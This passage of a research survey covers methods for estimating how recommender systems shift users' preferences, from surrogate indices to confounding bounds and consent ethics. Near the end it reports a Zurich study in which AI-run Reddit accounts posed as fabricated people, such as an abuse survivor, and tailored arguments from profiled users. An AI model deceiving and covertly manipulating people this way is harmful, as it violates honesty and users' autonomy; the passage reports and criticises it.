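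But this requires observing the state, and the state must contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. Hu and Wager give the example of a health app that doesn't record its users' moods. If a bad mood lasts for days and makes people ignore the app's prompts, two people with identical records may respond differently. Preferences that a platform can't observe can cause the same problem. Hu and Wager prove that evaluation with a hidden state is harder than with a fully observed one, but easier than with no assumptions about how the past affects the future.

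A fitted user model, such as the one Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated users, can also forecast many steps ahead without weights. This assumes that the model's predictions remain accurate for histories missing from the log. In the 30-step example, the model would have to predict how people respond to seeing A at least 27 times, though probably nobody in the log had seen it that often.

### Predicting late outcomes from early ones

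Surrogates are early measurements that stand in for a later outcome, as blood pressure can stand in for heart attacks in a medical trial. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and Guido Imbens and the statistician Hyunseung Kang developed a way to combine several surrogates into a "surrogate index". The researcher uses historical data to predict the long-term outcome from the early measurements, then runs a short experiment and applies the same prediction to the treatment and control groups. This requires deploying the new system, but only briefly.

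*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method. The first is that the short experiment is free of confounding, which randomization ensures. The second is that the relationship between early and late outcomes is the same in the historical data and the experiment. The third, called surrogacy, is that once we know a person's early measurements and background, knowing which system they used doesn't improve the prediction of their later outcome. Surrogacy fails if a system changes people in ways the early measurements don't capture.

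Suppose a platform's historical data show that users who pick A 10 percentage points more often in their first week lean towards A by 0.3 more six months later. The platform tests three changes for a week each:

| Change | Effect on picks of A in week one | Predicted effect on u after six months | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing beginners' videos that get people interested in A | +10 points | +0.3 | +0.3 |
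| Putting A at the top of the page | +10 points | +0.3 | 0 |
| Adding a chatbot that gradually makes A seem more worthwhile | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |

The surrogate gives the right answer only for the beginners' videos. Putting A at the top of the page changes clicks without changing tastes, while the chatbot changes tastes too slowly to affect clicks in the first week. Data from more users would make the predictions more precise but wouldn't correct these errors.

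Confounding in the historical data can also bias the estimate. People with a lot of free time may use a platform heavily both this week and six months later, but getting someone to use it more this week won't give them more free time. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows that such confounding can exaggerate long-term effects even when the early measurements capture every route by which the system affects the long-term outcome. It also describes a "surrogate paradox", in which short-term engagement rises while long-term retention falls.

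### How well surrogates work in practice

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The participants agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, but that reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content. For example, Facebook stopped using some of its quality signals, including ones that demoted clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as "trashy", watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months.

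In these cases, people's early behavior probably didn't reflect how their opinion of the platform was changing. A gradual change in what people want could be equally hard to see in the first few weeks.

Surrogates often work well for routine decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used 14 days of data from Netflix experiments to predict effects on day 63. Its conclusions matched those from the day-63 results about 95% of the time. But the surrogates identified only 79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the day-63 results, or 65% by another measure. Agreement can be high despite such misses if few changes are worth launching. If only a tenth were, a method could miss 35% of them and still agree with the long-term results 96.5% of the time.

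*Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes* (2020) compared estimates from a surrogate index with customers' actual revenue over 18 months. With more than a month of data, the two were indistinguishable. However, Sigerson and colleagues describe a 21-month advertising experiment on the internet radio service Pandora in which estimates from observational data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

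A surrogate can also stop working once a company optimizes for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. If the platform sends everyone a notification on day 7, more people will be active that day, but not necessarily on day 60.

Most surrogate methods assume that the early measurements capture the whole effect of a system. That assumption is harder to defend if people keep using the system after the experiment ends, because it can continue to change them. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) therefore links a series of predictions, using the measurements from each period to predict those in the next. This resembles a transition model, but it describes changes in measured behaviour rather than hidden preferences. Other recent methods relax different assumptions. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) treats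 early outcomes as imperfect indicators of later ones, and *The Proximal Surrogate Index* tries to account for unobserved confounding.

### Two studies of audio recommendations

*Long-term Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Saito, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2024) combines weights with surrogates. They divide the expected long-term outcome into a part that early reactions can predict and a part that also depends on what the system recommended. They estimate the first part with weights and the second with a fitted model.

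Their weights compare how common each early reaction would be under the two policies, instead of how often each policy shows each item. Suppose the policies are the same as in the earlier example, and people click on A 60% of the time and on B 40%. Then 50% of users click under the old policy and 58% would under the new one, so someone who clicks gets a weight of 1.16 and someone who doesn't gets 0.84. The average squared weight is about 1.03, compared with 1.64 when weighting by item.

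The method is correct on average if surrogacy holds, or if the fitted model correctly predicts the difference between any two items for people with the same early reactions. Saito and colleagues tested it on a music streaming service, where about four million randomly chosen users received one of three recommendation policies for three weeks in May 2023. The method used older logs and first-week streams, clicks, likes and dislikes to predict streams in the third week. Its mean squared error was 8% to 13% lower than that of the doubly robust method. (The paper gives a reduction of 9% to 15%, but those figures are how much larger the doubly robust method's errors were.)

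This is a useful improvement, but "long-term" here means three weeks. The method also evaluates one recommendation at a time, so it doesn't solve the problem of weighting a long sequence.

Spotify has looked further ahead. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, describe a podcast recommender that looks for shows people will keep listening to. For a show that someone hasn't tried, the score is

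score = chance of listening if recommended × (1 + expected number of later days with the show)

Later days count if they fall within about 60 days of the recommendation. A show that a user has a 10% chance of trying, and would return to on two later days, scores 0.3. A show with a 6% chance and nine later days scores 0.6, so the system recommends it even though the user is less likely to click on it.

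In the first of two randomized tests, each user received one recommendation, and the researchers tracked listening for 60 days. The recommenders they compared picked the same show for 37% of users. Among the rest, users of the new recommender spent 81% more time listening to the recommended show than users of a recommender that maximized immediate listening, although fewer of them tried it. The second test used the new scores for a whole row of recommendations over nine weeks. Total podcast listening in the eighth week was 1.7% higher. The two figures differ so much partly because the 81% covers only the recommended show, while the 1.7% covers all podcasts, so the 1.7% is the better guide to how much the system changed people's overall habits.

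The method needs much less data because it measures only listening to the recommended show. Maystre and colleagues estimate that detecting a difference in total podcast listening directly would take more than 120,000 times as much data. Measuring only one show requires assuming that recommending it doesn't affect how much people listen to others. Maystre and colleagues also assume that people who discover a show through a recommendation are as likely to keep listening as people who find it in other ways, such as searching. The first test supported this second assumption, since predicted and actual later listening matched closely.

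### Hidden preferences as confounders over time

*Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) shows how a preference missing from the logs can lead a company to choose the wrong policy. In its example, one item satisfies 70% of users, while another satisfies everyone in a niche and nobody else. The recommender has data on who belongs to the niche, but the analyst doesn't.

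Suppose 40% of users belong to the niche and the recommender shows users the item that suits them better 90% of the time. The niche item then satisfies 86% of the people who see it, because most of them are in the niche. An analyst who estimates propensities from how often each item appears would conclude that everyone should get the niche item, although it would satisfy only 40% of users. The mistake remained in simulations with two million records, and it passes standard checks. For example, the weights average 1, as they should, because the analyst calculated them from the same frequencies.

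A changing preference can cause this problem at every step, because it affects both what the recommender shows next and what the user wants later. In an earlier example, targeting made videos about A seem to add 0.18 a month to users' lean, though they had no effect. A transition model fitted to those logs would predict that a year of A adds 2.16 if none of the effect fades. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* found similar errors building up in a simulated shop that offered more discounts when customers were in a buying mood but didn't record their mood in the data.

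Hidden preferences don't bias the weights if the recommender chose its recommendations using only logged information and the platform saved the probability of each choice. But the weights become extremely noisy over many steps, and weighting by visited states to reduce the noise requires observing the preferences. This is the main obstacle to estimating long-run preference change from logs alone.

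Extra data can reduce bias in these estimates. In the simulated shop, random changes in costs affected customers only through discounts. Using data on these changes nearly removed the bias, although the estimates were noisier. A platform could add random variation to its recommendations to get such data. Without it, the platform may be able to calculate only a range of possible effects.

### Does higher retention mean that preferences changed?

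Almost all of this research estimates engagement, revenue or retention (whether people keep using a service). Suppose a platform carries mostly videos about topic A, and users who prefer topic B tend to leave. One new recommender raises retention from 60% to 70% by finding the few videos about B that these users would enjoy. Another also raises it to 70%, but by making these users prefer A. A perfect forecast of retention would be 70% for both, even though only the second changes what people want.

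Spotify's results are ambiguous in the same way. Someone who returns to a true-crime podcast for two months may always have liked true crime, or the podcast may have given her a taste for it. Maystre and colleagues treat lasting listening habits as a sign of long-term satisfaction, which is plausible, but their data can't show whether recommendations formed new tastes or satisfied existing ones.

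The same methods could estimate changes in preference if researchers replaced retention with repeated survey answers. But few people answer surveys. If only 2% of the 100,000 logged users in the ten-step example did, the effective sample size would fall from 710 users to about 14. A surrogate index could predict later answers from early behaviour, but researchers would first have to collect those answers over a long period.

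Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments can show whether a surrogate works. Most platforms would design them to check predictions of users' activity. Asking participants the same questions about their interests at the start and end would also show whether the surrogate can predict changes in what people want.

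## How wrong can an estimate of influence be, and can the error be bounded?

Suppose a company forecasts, without running a long experiment, that a new feed would move its users towards topic A by 0.8 in ten weeks. To get this figure, it has to infer users' current preferences from their choices, fit a transition model, simulate the new feed and subtract a baseline. It then has to judge whether the result is acceptable. An error at one step affects all the later ones, and it can shrink or grow along the way.

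### How errors carry over

Take a transition model with constant exposure:

u_next = a·u + b

where a is the share of a lean that remains from one week to the next, and b is the feed's weekly push towards A. A user who starts at zero reaches

u after n weeks = b × (1 − aⁿ) / (1 − a)

If a is 0.90, she will be at 6.51b after ten weeks and eventually settle at 10b. If a researcher estimates a as 0.95, he will forecast 8.03b after ten weeks and 20b in the long run. His forecast is 23% too high at ten weeks, 87% too high after a year and eventually double the true value.

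Checking the model's predictions for the following week would barely reveal the problem. With b = 0.1 and β = 1, a user who has spent ten weeks with the feed will pick A 66.5% of the time in the next week, while the researcher's model predicts 67.2%. A large platform could detect this difference, but a minor seasonal change in what people watch could also cause it. The gap grows in the long run, when the same user will pick A 73% of the time and the model predicts 88%.

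A mistake about where the user starts matters less over time if her lean fades. If the researcher overestimates her initial lean by 0.5 and a is 0.90, his forecast for week ten will be only 0.17 too high. But under biased assimilation, which turns mild leans into extreme ones, a small mistake about a nearly neutral user can reverse the forecast.

The choice model can cause errors before the forecast begins. Assuming the wrong value for a constant β only scales the estimates of u, but if β changes during the study, the researcher may get the direction of a shift in u wrong. Suppose a user's u falls from 0.6 to 0.5 while β rises from 1 to 1.5. She now picks A 68% of the time instead of 65%, so a researcher who assumes β is constant will conclude that she has come to like A more.

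An error in a, the fraction of a user's preference u that carries over from one week to the next, can have a larger effect when the simulated feed responds to its users. Suppose a is 0.9 but the researcher estimates it as 0.95, and the feed shows more of A to people who lean towards A, which adds 0.05u to the weekly push b. The user's preference the following week is then 0.95u + b, and it eventually settles at 20b. The researcher's model predicts u + b, so the simulated preference changes by b every week and never settles.

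Subtracting a baseline can remove an error or make it much worse. Suppose users' preferences would end at 1.0 on some scale with the new feed and 0.9 with the old one, so the new feed induces a shift of 0.1. If a researcher overestimates both figures by 10%, his estimate of the shift will be 0.11. If he overestimates only the first, it will be 0.2, and if he overestimates only the second, it will be 0.01.

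The last step is to judge whether the feed is acceptable. If the company rejects any feed that shifts people by more than 0.15, an estimate of 0.2 leads it to reject a feed it should have accepted. The same error would do no harm if the limit were 0.5. Whether the limit should be 0.15 or 0.5 is a question about values, which the company can't answer by improving its estimates.

### Why optimization makes errors worse

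If a company uses a model to compare many feeds and picks the one with the smallest estimated shift in users' preferences, it will tend to pick one whose shift the model underestimates. Suppose it compares 100 feeds, each of which would really shift users by 0.5, and the model's estimates are correct on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.2. The smallest of the 100 estimates will typically be about zero. The model is as accurate as before, but the company has picked the feed whose shift it underestimates most.

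Reinforcement learning searches through far more than 100 policies. In training on a learned user model, each policy earns

predicted reward = true reward + model error

so a change that increases the model's error counts for as much as a change that really serves users better. The training can also find policies that steer people towards unusual preferences or histories, where the model had little data and its errors are large. In the simulations by Carroll and colleagues, for instance, the learned model overstated an unpenalized recommender's total score by more when the recommender had trained on that model than when it had trained on the true users.

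The company could check the chosen feed with a second model, fitted to different users. This would reveal errors that arose by chance. It would not reveal errors that both models share because they use the same wrong choice model or were fitted to confounded logs like those in Jeunen and London's example.

Another remedy is to optimize the worst case instead of the best estimate. Suppose one feed has an estimated engagement of 10, but the true value could be anywhere from 4 to 16. A second feed has an estimate of 8 and a range of 7 to 9. The second is the better choice under this rule because its worst case is 7 rather than 4. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this idea to data with hidden confounding. It trains a policy for the worst environment compatible with the data, so the policy should do at least as well in the real one if the method's assumptions hold.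 This guarantee covers only what the reward measures. If the reward is engagement, the policy could still change people's preferences greatly, and a company that wanted to prevent this would also need an upper bound on the shift.

### Bounds when some people don't answer

To calculate a worst case, a researcher needs a range that must contain the true value. Suppose, for example, that a platform asks its users a follow-up question, 60% of them answer, and 30% of those who answer have shifted towards A. If none of the users who didn't answer shifted, the total is 18% of all users, and if all of them did, it is 58%. Finding such a range is called partial identification. Surveying a hundred times as many users would not narrow the range if the response rate stayed the same.

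Suppose also that chance determined who got the new feed, and that in the control group 60% of users answered and 20% of those had shifted. The table shows how the ranges for each group and for the difference between them depend on what the researcher assumes about people who didn't answer.

| Assumption about people who didn't answer | New feed | Control group | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
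| None | 18% to 58% | 12% to 52% | −34 to +46 |
| They were no more likely to shift than people who answered | 18% to 30% | 12% to 20% | −2 to +18 |
| Their odds of shifting were between half and double those of people who answered | 25% to 36% | 16% to 25% | −0.3 to +20 |
| They were just as likely to shift | 30% | 20% | +10 |

One more assumption can therefore cut the range for the new feed from 40 points to about 12. The odds assumption is often easier to defend than assuming that people who don't answer are exactly like those who do, and the researcher can vary its strength. Here the result stays positive as long as the two groups' odds differ by a factor of less than about 1.96. He can then use what he knows about who ignores surveys to judge whether a factor of two is plausible.

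### How much hidden confounding would it take?

The same approach works when the researcher has everyone's answers but doesn't know why some people saw A and others didn't. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) shows that its model of missing answers satisfies a condition that statisticians use for hidden confounding. That condition belongs to the marginal sensitivity model, which Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006:

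1/Γ ≤ (odds of exposure given a person's record and the hidden factor) / (odds of exposure given the record alone) ≤ Γ

If Γ is 1, the hidden factor has no effect on what people see, and the data determine the answer. If Γ is 2, the factor can at most double or halve a person's odds of seeing particular content. Without claiming to know Γ, the researcher increases it until the conclusion fails.

Suppose the logs of 2,000 otherwise similar users contain the following:

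| | Came to prefer A | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw A | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Did not see A | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

Seeing A appears to raise the share who come to prefer it by 15 points, from 25% to 40%. To find the range of effects for a given Γ, the researcher gives each record an adjustable weight. The formula for the limits, which appears in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026), is

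lowest weight = p + (1 − p)/Γ

highest weight = p + Γ(1 − p)

where p is the share of people in that row, here 0.5. The weights within a row must average 1. With Γ = 1.6, they can range from 0.8125 to 1.3. To make the effect as small as possible, the researcher gives the lowest weight to people who saw A and came to prefer it, which reduces 40% to 32.5%. He gives the highest weight to people who came to prefer A without seeing it, which raises 25% to 32.5%. The effect is then zero.

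| Γ | Possible effect of seeing A, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | +15 |
| 1.2 | +9.2 to +21.1 |
| 1.4 | +4.3 to +26.6 |
| 1.6 | 0 to +30.9 |
| 2 | −7.5 to +36.3 |
| No limit | −42.5 to +57.5 |

So the conclusion that A changed people's preferences fails at Γ = 1.6. The same table would arise without any effect if 650 of the users were going to come to prefer A anyway and the recommender, using searches it didn't log, showed A to 400 of them. Their odds of seeing A would be 400 to 250, or 1.6, compared with 1 for users as a whole.

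*Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (2025) defines a finding's sensitivity value as the point at which the finding fails. This value depends on the sensitivity model used. Paul Rosenbaum's older model compares the odds for two people with the same record instead of comparing one person with the average. In this example, the users who were going to prefer A had odds of 1.6 and the others had 0.8, so the sensitivity value under Rosenbaum's model is 1.6/0.8 = 2. A value of 2 in one study may therefore be no more reassuring than 1.6 in another study that uses a different model.

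Both models allow the hidden factor to determine the outcome completely. The E-value, introduced by Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding, limits the factor's link with the outcome as well as its link with exposure. If R is the ratio of the two shares, the formula is

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

R is 1.6 here, which gives 2.6. A hidden factor could explain away the result if its associations with seeing A and with coming to prefer A both had risk ratios of 2.6, but not if both associations were weaker.

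Whether a Γ of 1.6 is reassuring depends on the recommender. The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in the earlier targeting example correspond to a Γ of 4, because half of the users were drifting. Companies build recommenders to target people, so values well above 1.6 are plausible on a personalized feed.

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) suggests calibrating the parameter Γ against bounds from another source, and does so using a job-training study with randomly assigned eligibility. A platform could use a small experiment similarly. If the experiment found that seeing A raised the share by only 5 points, compared with 15 in the logs, Γ would have to be at least 1.4 to account for the gap. The platform could then treat 1.4 as a minimum when analysing similar logs.

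Random variation can also narrow the range without any assumption about Γ. Suppose the platform promotes A to a random half of its users, so that 90% of them see it, compared with 10% of the other half. The promotion is an instrument, meaning that it affects the outcome only by changing who sees A. If 40% of the people who see A in the promoted half come to prefer it, the share that would do so if everyone saw A is between 36% and 46%. If 25% of the people who don't see A in the other half come to prefer it, the share that would do so if nobody saw A is between 22.5% and 32.5%. The effect is therefore between 3.5 and 23.5 points, which is positive throughout. If the promotion were weaker, so that 80% of the promoted half and 20% of the other half saw A, with the other figures unchanged, the range would be −8 to 32 points and the sign would remain uncertain. *Partial Identification Learning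 with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (2026) notes that instruments can narrow bounds considerably, but the bounds hold only if the instrument is valid.

### Bounds over many steps

Confounding that looks small in one week can overwhelm an estimate over ten. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that is easy to adapt to a feed. Suppose half of a platform's users will come to prefer A whatever they see. Each week, the recommender shows A to these users with probability 0.586 and to the others with probability 0.414, which is a Γ of 2 in Rosenbaum's model. A researcher then compares people who saw only A with people who saw only B.

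| Weeks | Prefer A after seeing only A | Prefer A after seeing only B | Apparent effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.6% | 41.4% | 17 |
| 5 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 70 |
| 10 | 97.0% | 3.0% | 94 |

The true effect is zero in every row. Among people who see only A, the ratio of those who would have preferred it anyway to those who wouldn't is Γ^(T/2) after T weeks, or 32 to 1 after ten. A bound that allows for this much confounding must widen just as fast. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that bounds which allow confounding at every decision are almost uninformative after more than a handful of steps. More data wouldn't reduce this problem, which is separate from the noise in long products of weights.

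Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that hidden confounding affects only one decision. They tested their method on a simulator of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in which doctors' first decision about antibiotics depended on information missing from the records and later treatment depended on the recorded measurements. With a true Γ of 5, their bounds showed that starting antibiotics immediately was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A cruder bound, which divides every good outcome by Γ and multiplies every bad one by it, showed this only up to 1.75. In a second simulation, about therapy for autistic children, the standard method ranked the worse of two treatment plans higher, and the bounds correctly showed that confounding could explain its apparent advantage.

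A platform might meet the one-decision condition if it used unlogged data from an advertiser to choose a new user's first slate, then relied only on logged clicks. It wouldn't meet the condition if it used the advertiser's data every week. Namkoong and colleagues say that extending their approach to even two to five confounded decisions would require new methods.

Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, allow confounding at every step but assume that past recommendations can't affect the hidden factor. For example, a sudden news event may change both what the recommender shows this week and what people do next, but the recommender didn't cause it. Kallus and Zhou derive bounds on a policy's long-run average performance that are as narrow as the data and assumptions allow. Without the assumption about the hidden factor,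 they argue, bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative".

This restriction excludes the case that matters most for preference change. If the hidden factor is what the user currently wants, and the feed changes what she wants, then past recommendations affect the hidden factor. *Amortizing Causal Sensitivity Analysis via Prior Data-Fitted Networks* (2026), which covers a broad family of sensitivity models, also assumes that exposure can't influence the hidden factor. That is reasonable for preferences people had before a single exposure, but not for their preferences midway through a year on a platform.

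In *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, Bruns-Smith (2022) shows how much easier it is to bound the error when the hidden factor doesn't persist from one step to the next. In a 20-step task with confounding only at the first step, his lower bound on a policy's score was 0.3 points below the ordinary estimate, while the bound from Namkoong and colleagues, which allows the hidden factor to persist, was almost 49 points below. The two methods define Γ differently, which explains part of the gap, but even when he used the same value for both, the Namkoong bounds were too wide to use in two of his four test environments. Kallus and Zhou write that a fixed personal trait can also satisfy their condition, whereas Bruns-Smith treats lasting traits as the harder case. People's preferences usually last from one week to the next, so a recommender will usually face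 the harder case.

Bruns-Smith calculated his bounds for horizons of 1 to 200 steps, and the gap between the bound and the ordinary estimate also grew with the horizon, especially when Γ was 10. He narrowed the bounds by adding a second limit, Δ, on how much the hidden factor can change the odds of moving to each state. In one environment, before Γ reached 3, bounds that used only Γ had stopped guaranteeing that the new policy was better than the old one. With Δ set to 2, the guarantee held for every Γ he tested, up to 10. Researchers have to justify Δ from knowledge of how people change, so a psychological experiment could make the bounds from logs more useful.

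The fading rule shows why such knowledge helps. Suppose confounding can distort the estimated weekly push by at most e in either direction. If 90% of a lean remains each week, the error in u is at most 6.5e after ten weeks and 10e in the long run, because old errors fade along with old influence. If nothing fades, the maximum error grows by e every week without limit. Both bounds grow far more slowly than the ratio of 32 to 1, but only because the researcher has assumed a transition model.

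More recent work covers more cases but hasn't removed the basic difficulty. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) considers policies that raise or lower people's odds of exposure, which resembles adjusting a feed more than showing everyone A does. It derives exact bounds for two time periods and says they extend to more, but finds that turning them into practical estimators is hard. *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) extends the E-value to repeated exposures, so a researcher could check whether a result is more vulnerable to confounding in the first month than in the sixth. *Causal Inference on Networks under Misspecified Exposure Mappings* (2026) develops bounds for cases where people affect one another and the researcher may be wrong about how. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of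 Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) still concludes that confounded records can't determine a policy's value without further assumptions or extra variables.

### Which claims survive which errors

Someone assessing a system might claim that it changed people's preferences in some way, that it moved them towards A, that it moved them further towards A than another system would, or that it moved them by 0.8. These claims need different amounts of evidence. The table shows whether each claim still holds given some of the errors above. In the table, "shift" means an induced shift, and policies are ranked by how far they move people towards A.

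| Error | There was a shift | Its direction | Ranking of policies | Its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β is wrong, but constant and the same under every policy | Survives | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| β differs between policies | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Fails |
| The fading rate is wrong by the same amount for every policy | Survives | Survives | Survives | Fails |
| The baseline is wrong | Can fail | Can fail | Survives | Fails |
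| The method recovers one user's u only up to an unknown invertible transformation | Survives | Can fail | Can fail | Fails |
| Hidden confounding | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail | Fails |

A ranking of two policies is often correct even when the estimates are wrong, because the same error affects both. Suppose one feed has a weekly push of 0.1 and another has a push of 0.08, and the researcher knows only that a is between 0.85 and 0.95. After ten weeks, the first feed will have moved people by 0.54 to 0.80 and the second by 0.43 to 0.64. These ranges overlap, but if a is the same for both feeds, the first always moves people further. A researcher who compared only the ranges would miss this ranking.

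The ranking can be wrong if the policies have different errors. Suppose the first feed also encourages people to follow new accounts, so that 95% of a lean remains each week instead of 90%. The second feed has a stronger push of 0.15 but doesn't change how much of a lean remains. A researcher who assumed 90% for both would conclude that the second feed always moves people further. That would be true for about the first 22 weeks, but in the long run the first feed moves people by 2.0 and the second by only 1.5. A ranking is also less trustworthy if the company optimized one of the policies against the model, because the error for that policy is probably larger and more in its favour.

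The baseline matters again if the company ranks policies by how far from it they leave people, in either direction, as it might if it wanted to avoid influence. If one policy leaves users at 0.8 and another at 1.4, the first is closer to a baseline of 0.1 and the second is closer to a baseline of 1.2. A company could estimate both end states perfectly and still choose the more influential policy because it estimated the baseline badly.

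For hidden confounding, the researcher can report the Γ at which each claim fails. In the table of 2,000 users, the claim that seeing A had a positive effect fails at 1.6, the claim that the effect was at least 10 points fails at about 1.2, and the claim that it was exactly 15 points fails as soon as Γ exceeds 1. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends trusting an evaluation when the range is narrow and collecting more data when it is wide. A wide range may still be enough for a particular decision. If a regulator's limit were 40 points, a range of −7.5 to 36.3 would be enough to clear the feed, provided Γ was at most 2. If the limit were 10 points, the company would need better evidence, such as data from the random promotion of A. Kallus and Zhou similarly recommend using bounds to decide whether to collect more data or run a randomized trial, rather than to replace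 either.

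## When may researchers deliberately change people's preferences or emotions?

Promoting topic A to a random half of users narrows the range of possible effects, but it may also make some of those users like A more. Randomized experiments give the strongest evidence that a system changes people, but they work by changing people, perhaps in ways those people wouldn't have agreed to. Asking for consent first may alter the result, because someone who knows a chatbot is trying to persuade her may resist or play along. Researchers ran two well-known experiments without asking participants for consent.

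### Emotions on Facebook

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) tested whether emotions spread through Facebook's News Feed. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users. One experiment hid some posts containing a positive word, and another hid some containing a negative word. Each of these posts had a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden on any viewing, depending on the user's ID. Two control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. Software then counted the emotional words in users' own posts.

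| Change to the feed | Positive words per 10,000 written | Negative words per 10,000 written |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer positive posts | 10 fewer | 4 more |
| Fewer negative posts | 6 more | 7 fewer |

The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argue that people weren't just copying what they read, because hiding negative posts made them write more positive words. But hiding negative posts raises the share of positive ones in the feed, so people who just copied the feed's tone would also write more positive words. The study is therefore better evidence about what people wrote than about how they felt.

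The small average effects don't prove that the experiment was harmless, since a few people may have reacted strongly. Kramer and colleagues argue that tiny effects matter on Facebook because even the smallest would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. Any harm would have to be multiplied in the same way.

The paper stated that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that participants gave no further consent and that the experiment had no meaningful outside ethical review. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its review board didn't need to oversee the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In the July 2014 *Editorial Expression of Concern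 and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, defended publishing the paper but wrote that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. As a private company, Facebook didn't have to follow the US rules for research on people.

### AI comments on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's moderators revealed this in April 2025. Over about four months, AI-run accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The researchers measured success by "deltas", which members award to comments that change or seriously challenge their view. A delta records what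 a member says at the time, so it can't show whether any change lasted.

Some of the accounts used made-up personal histories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments from accounts posing as a survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. For some comments, a second AI model guessed the member's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history so that the first model could tailor its arguments. The researchers falsely told this second model that users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

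The researchers wrote in their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), that they were motivated by the risk that malicious actors will use AI to manipulate public opinion. They defended the experiment by saying that forum members ask for opposing arguments, that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, and that they had checked every comment for harm. They admitted breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but said the topic's importance justified it, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The programmer Simon Willison reports that the moderators replied that researchers had already studied AI manipulation extensively without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. The moderators also told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who approach them first.

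Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university first told the moderators that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that the risks were minimal and suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It later told 404 Media that its ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. This advice wasn't binding. The university also said the lead researcher had left before the experiment began, which made it unclear who was responsible, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. The researchers apologized and decided not to publish.

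### The argument for testing without consent

Companies constantly change their feeds without asking anyone. If a company may give a new feed to all its users, it seems odd to stop it from giving the feed to half of them to measure the effect. The software company Pearson Education drew criticism for randomly showing encouraging messages to some students and not others. Students who got no messages attempted more problems, so without the test the company might have given everyone the version with messages, which worked less well.

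*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) investigated such criticism in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Each person rated a decision to adopt policy A, to adopt policy B or to run an experiment comparing the two. None of the descriptions mentioned consent. In the studies where the researchers examined people's reasons, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with under 1% of those who read about a single policy. The table shows the share who objected to each decision in four of the scenarios.

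| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirement plans | 19% | 19% | 37% |
| Self-driving cars | 12% | 19% | 28% |
| Poverty relief | 24% | 11% | 35% |
| Basic income | 21% | 19% | 22% |

In the first three rows, the share who objected to the experiment is close to the sum of the shares who objected to each policy. This could happen without any dislike of experiments, if mostly different people object to A and to B, and both groups object to a test that includes the policy they dislike. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) make this criticism in *Experimentation Aversion*. When they estimated how each person would rate the worse of the two policies, the average was 3.44 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.48 for the experiment. Meyer's team disputes their conclusion, and in its own comparison the worse policy averaged 3.61 and the experiment 3.31.

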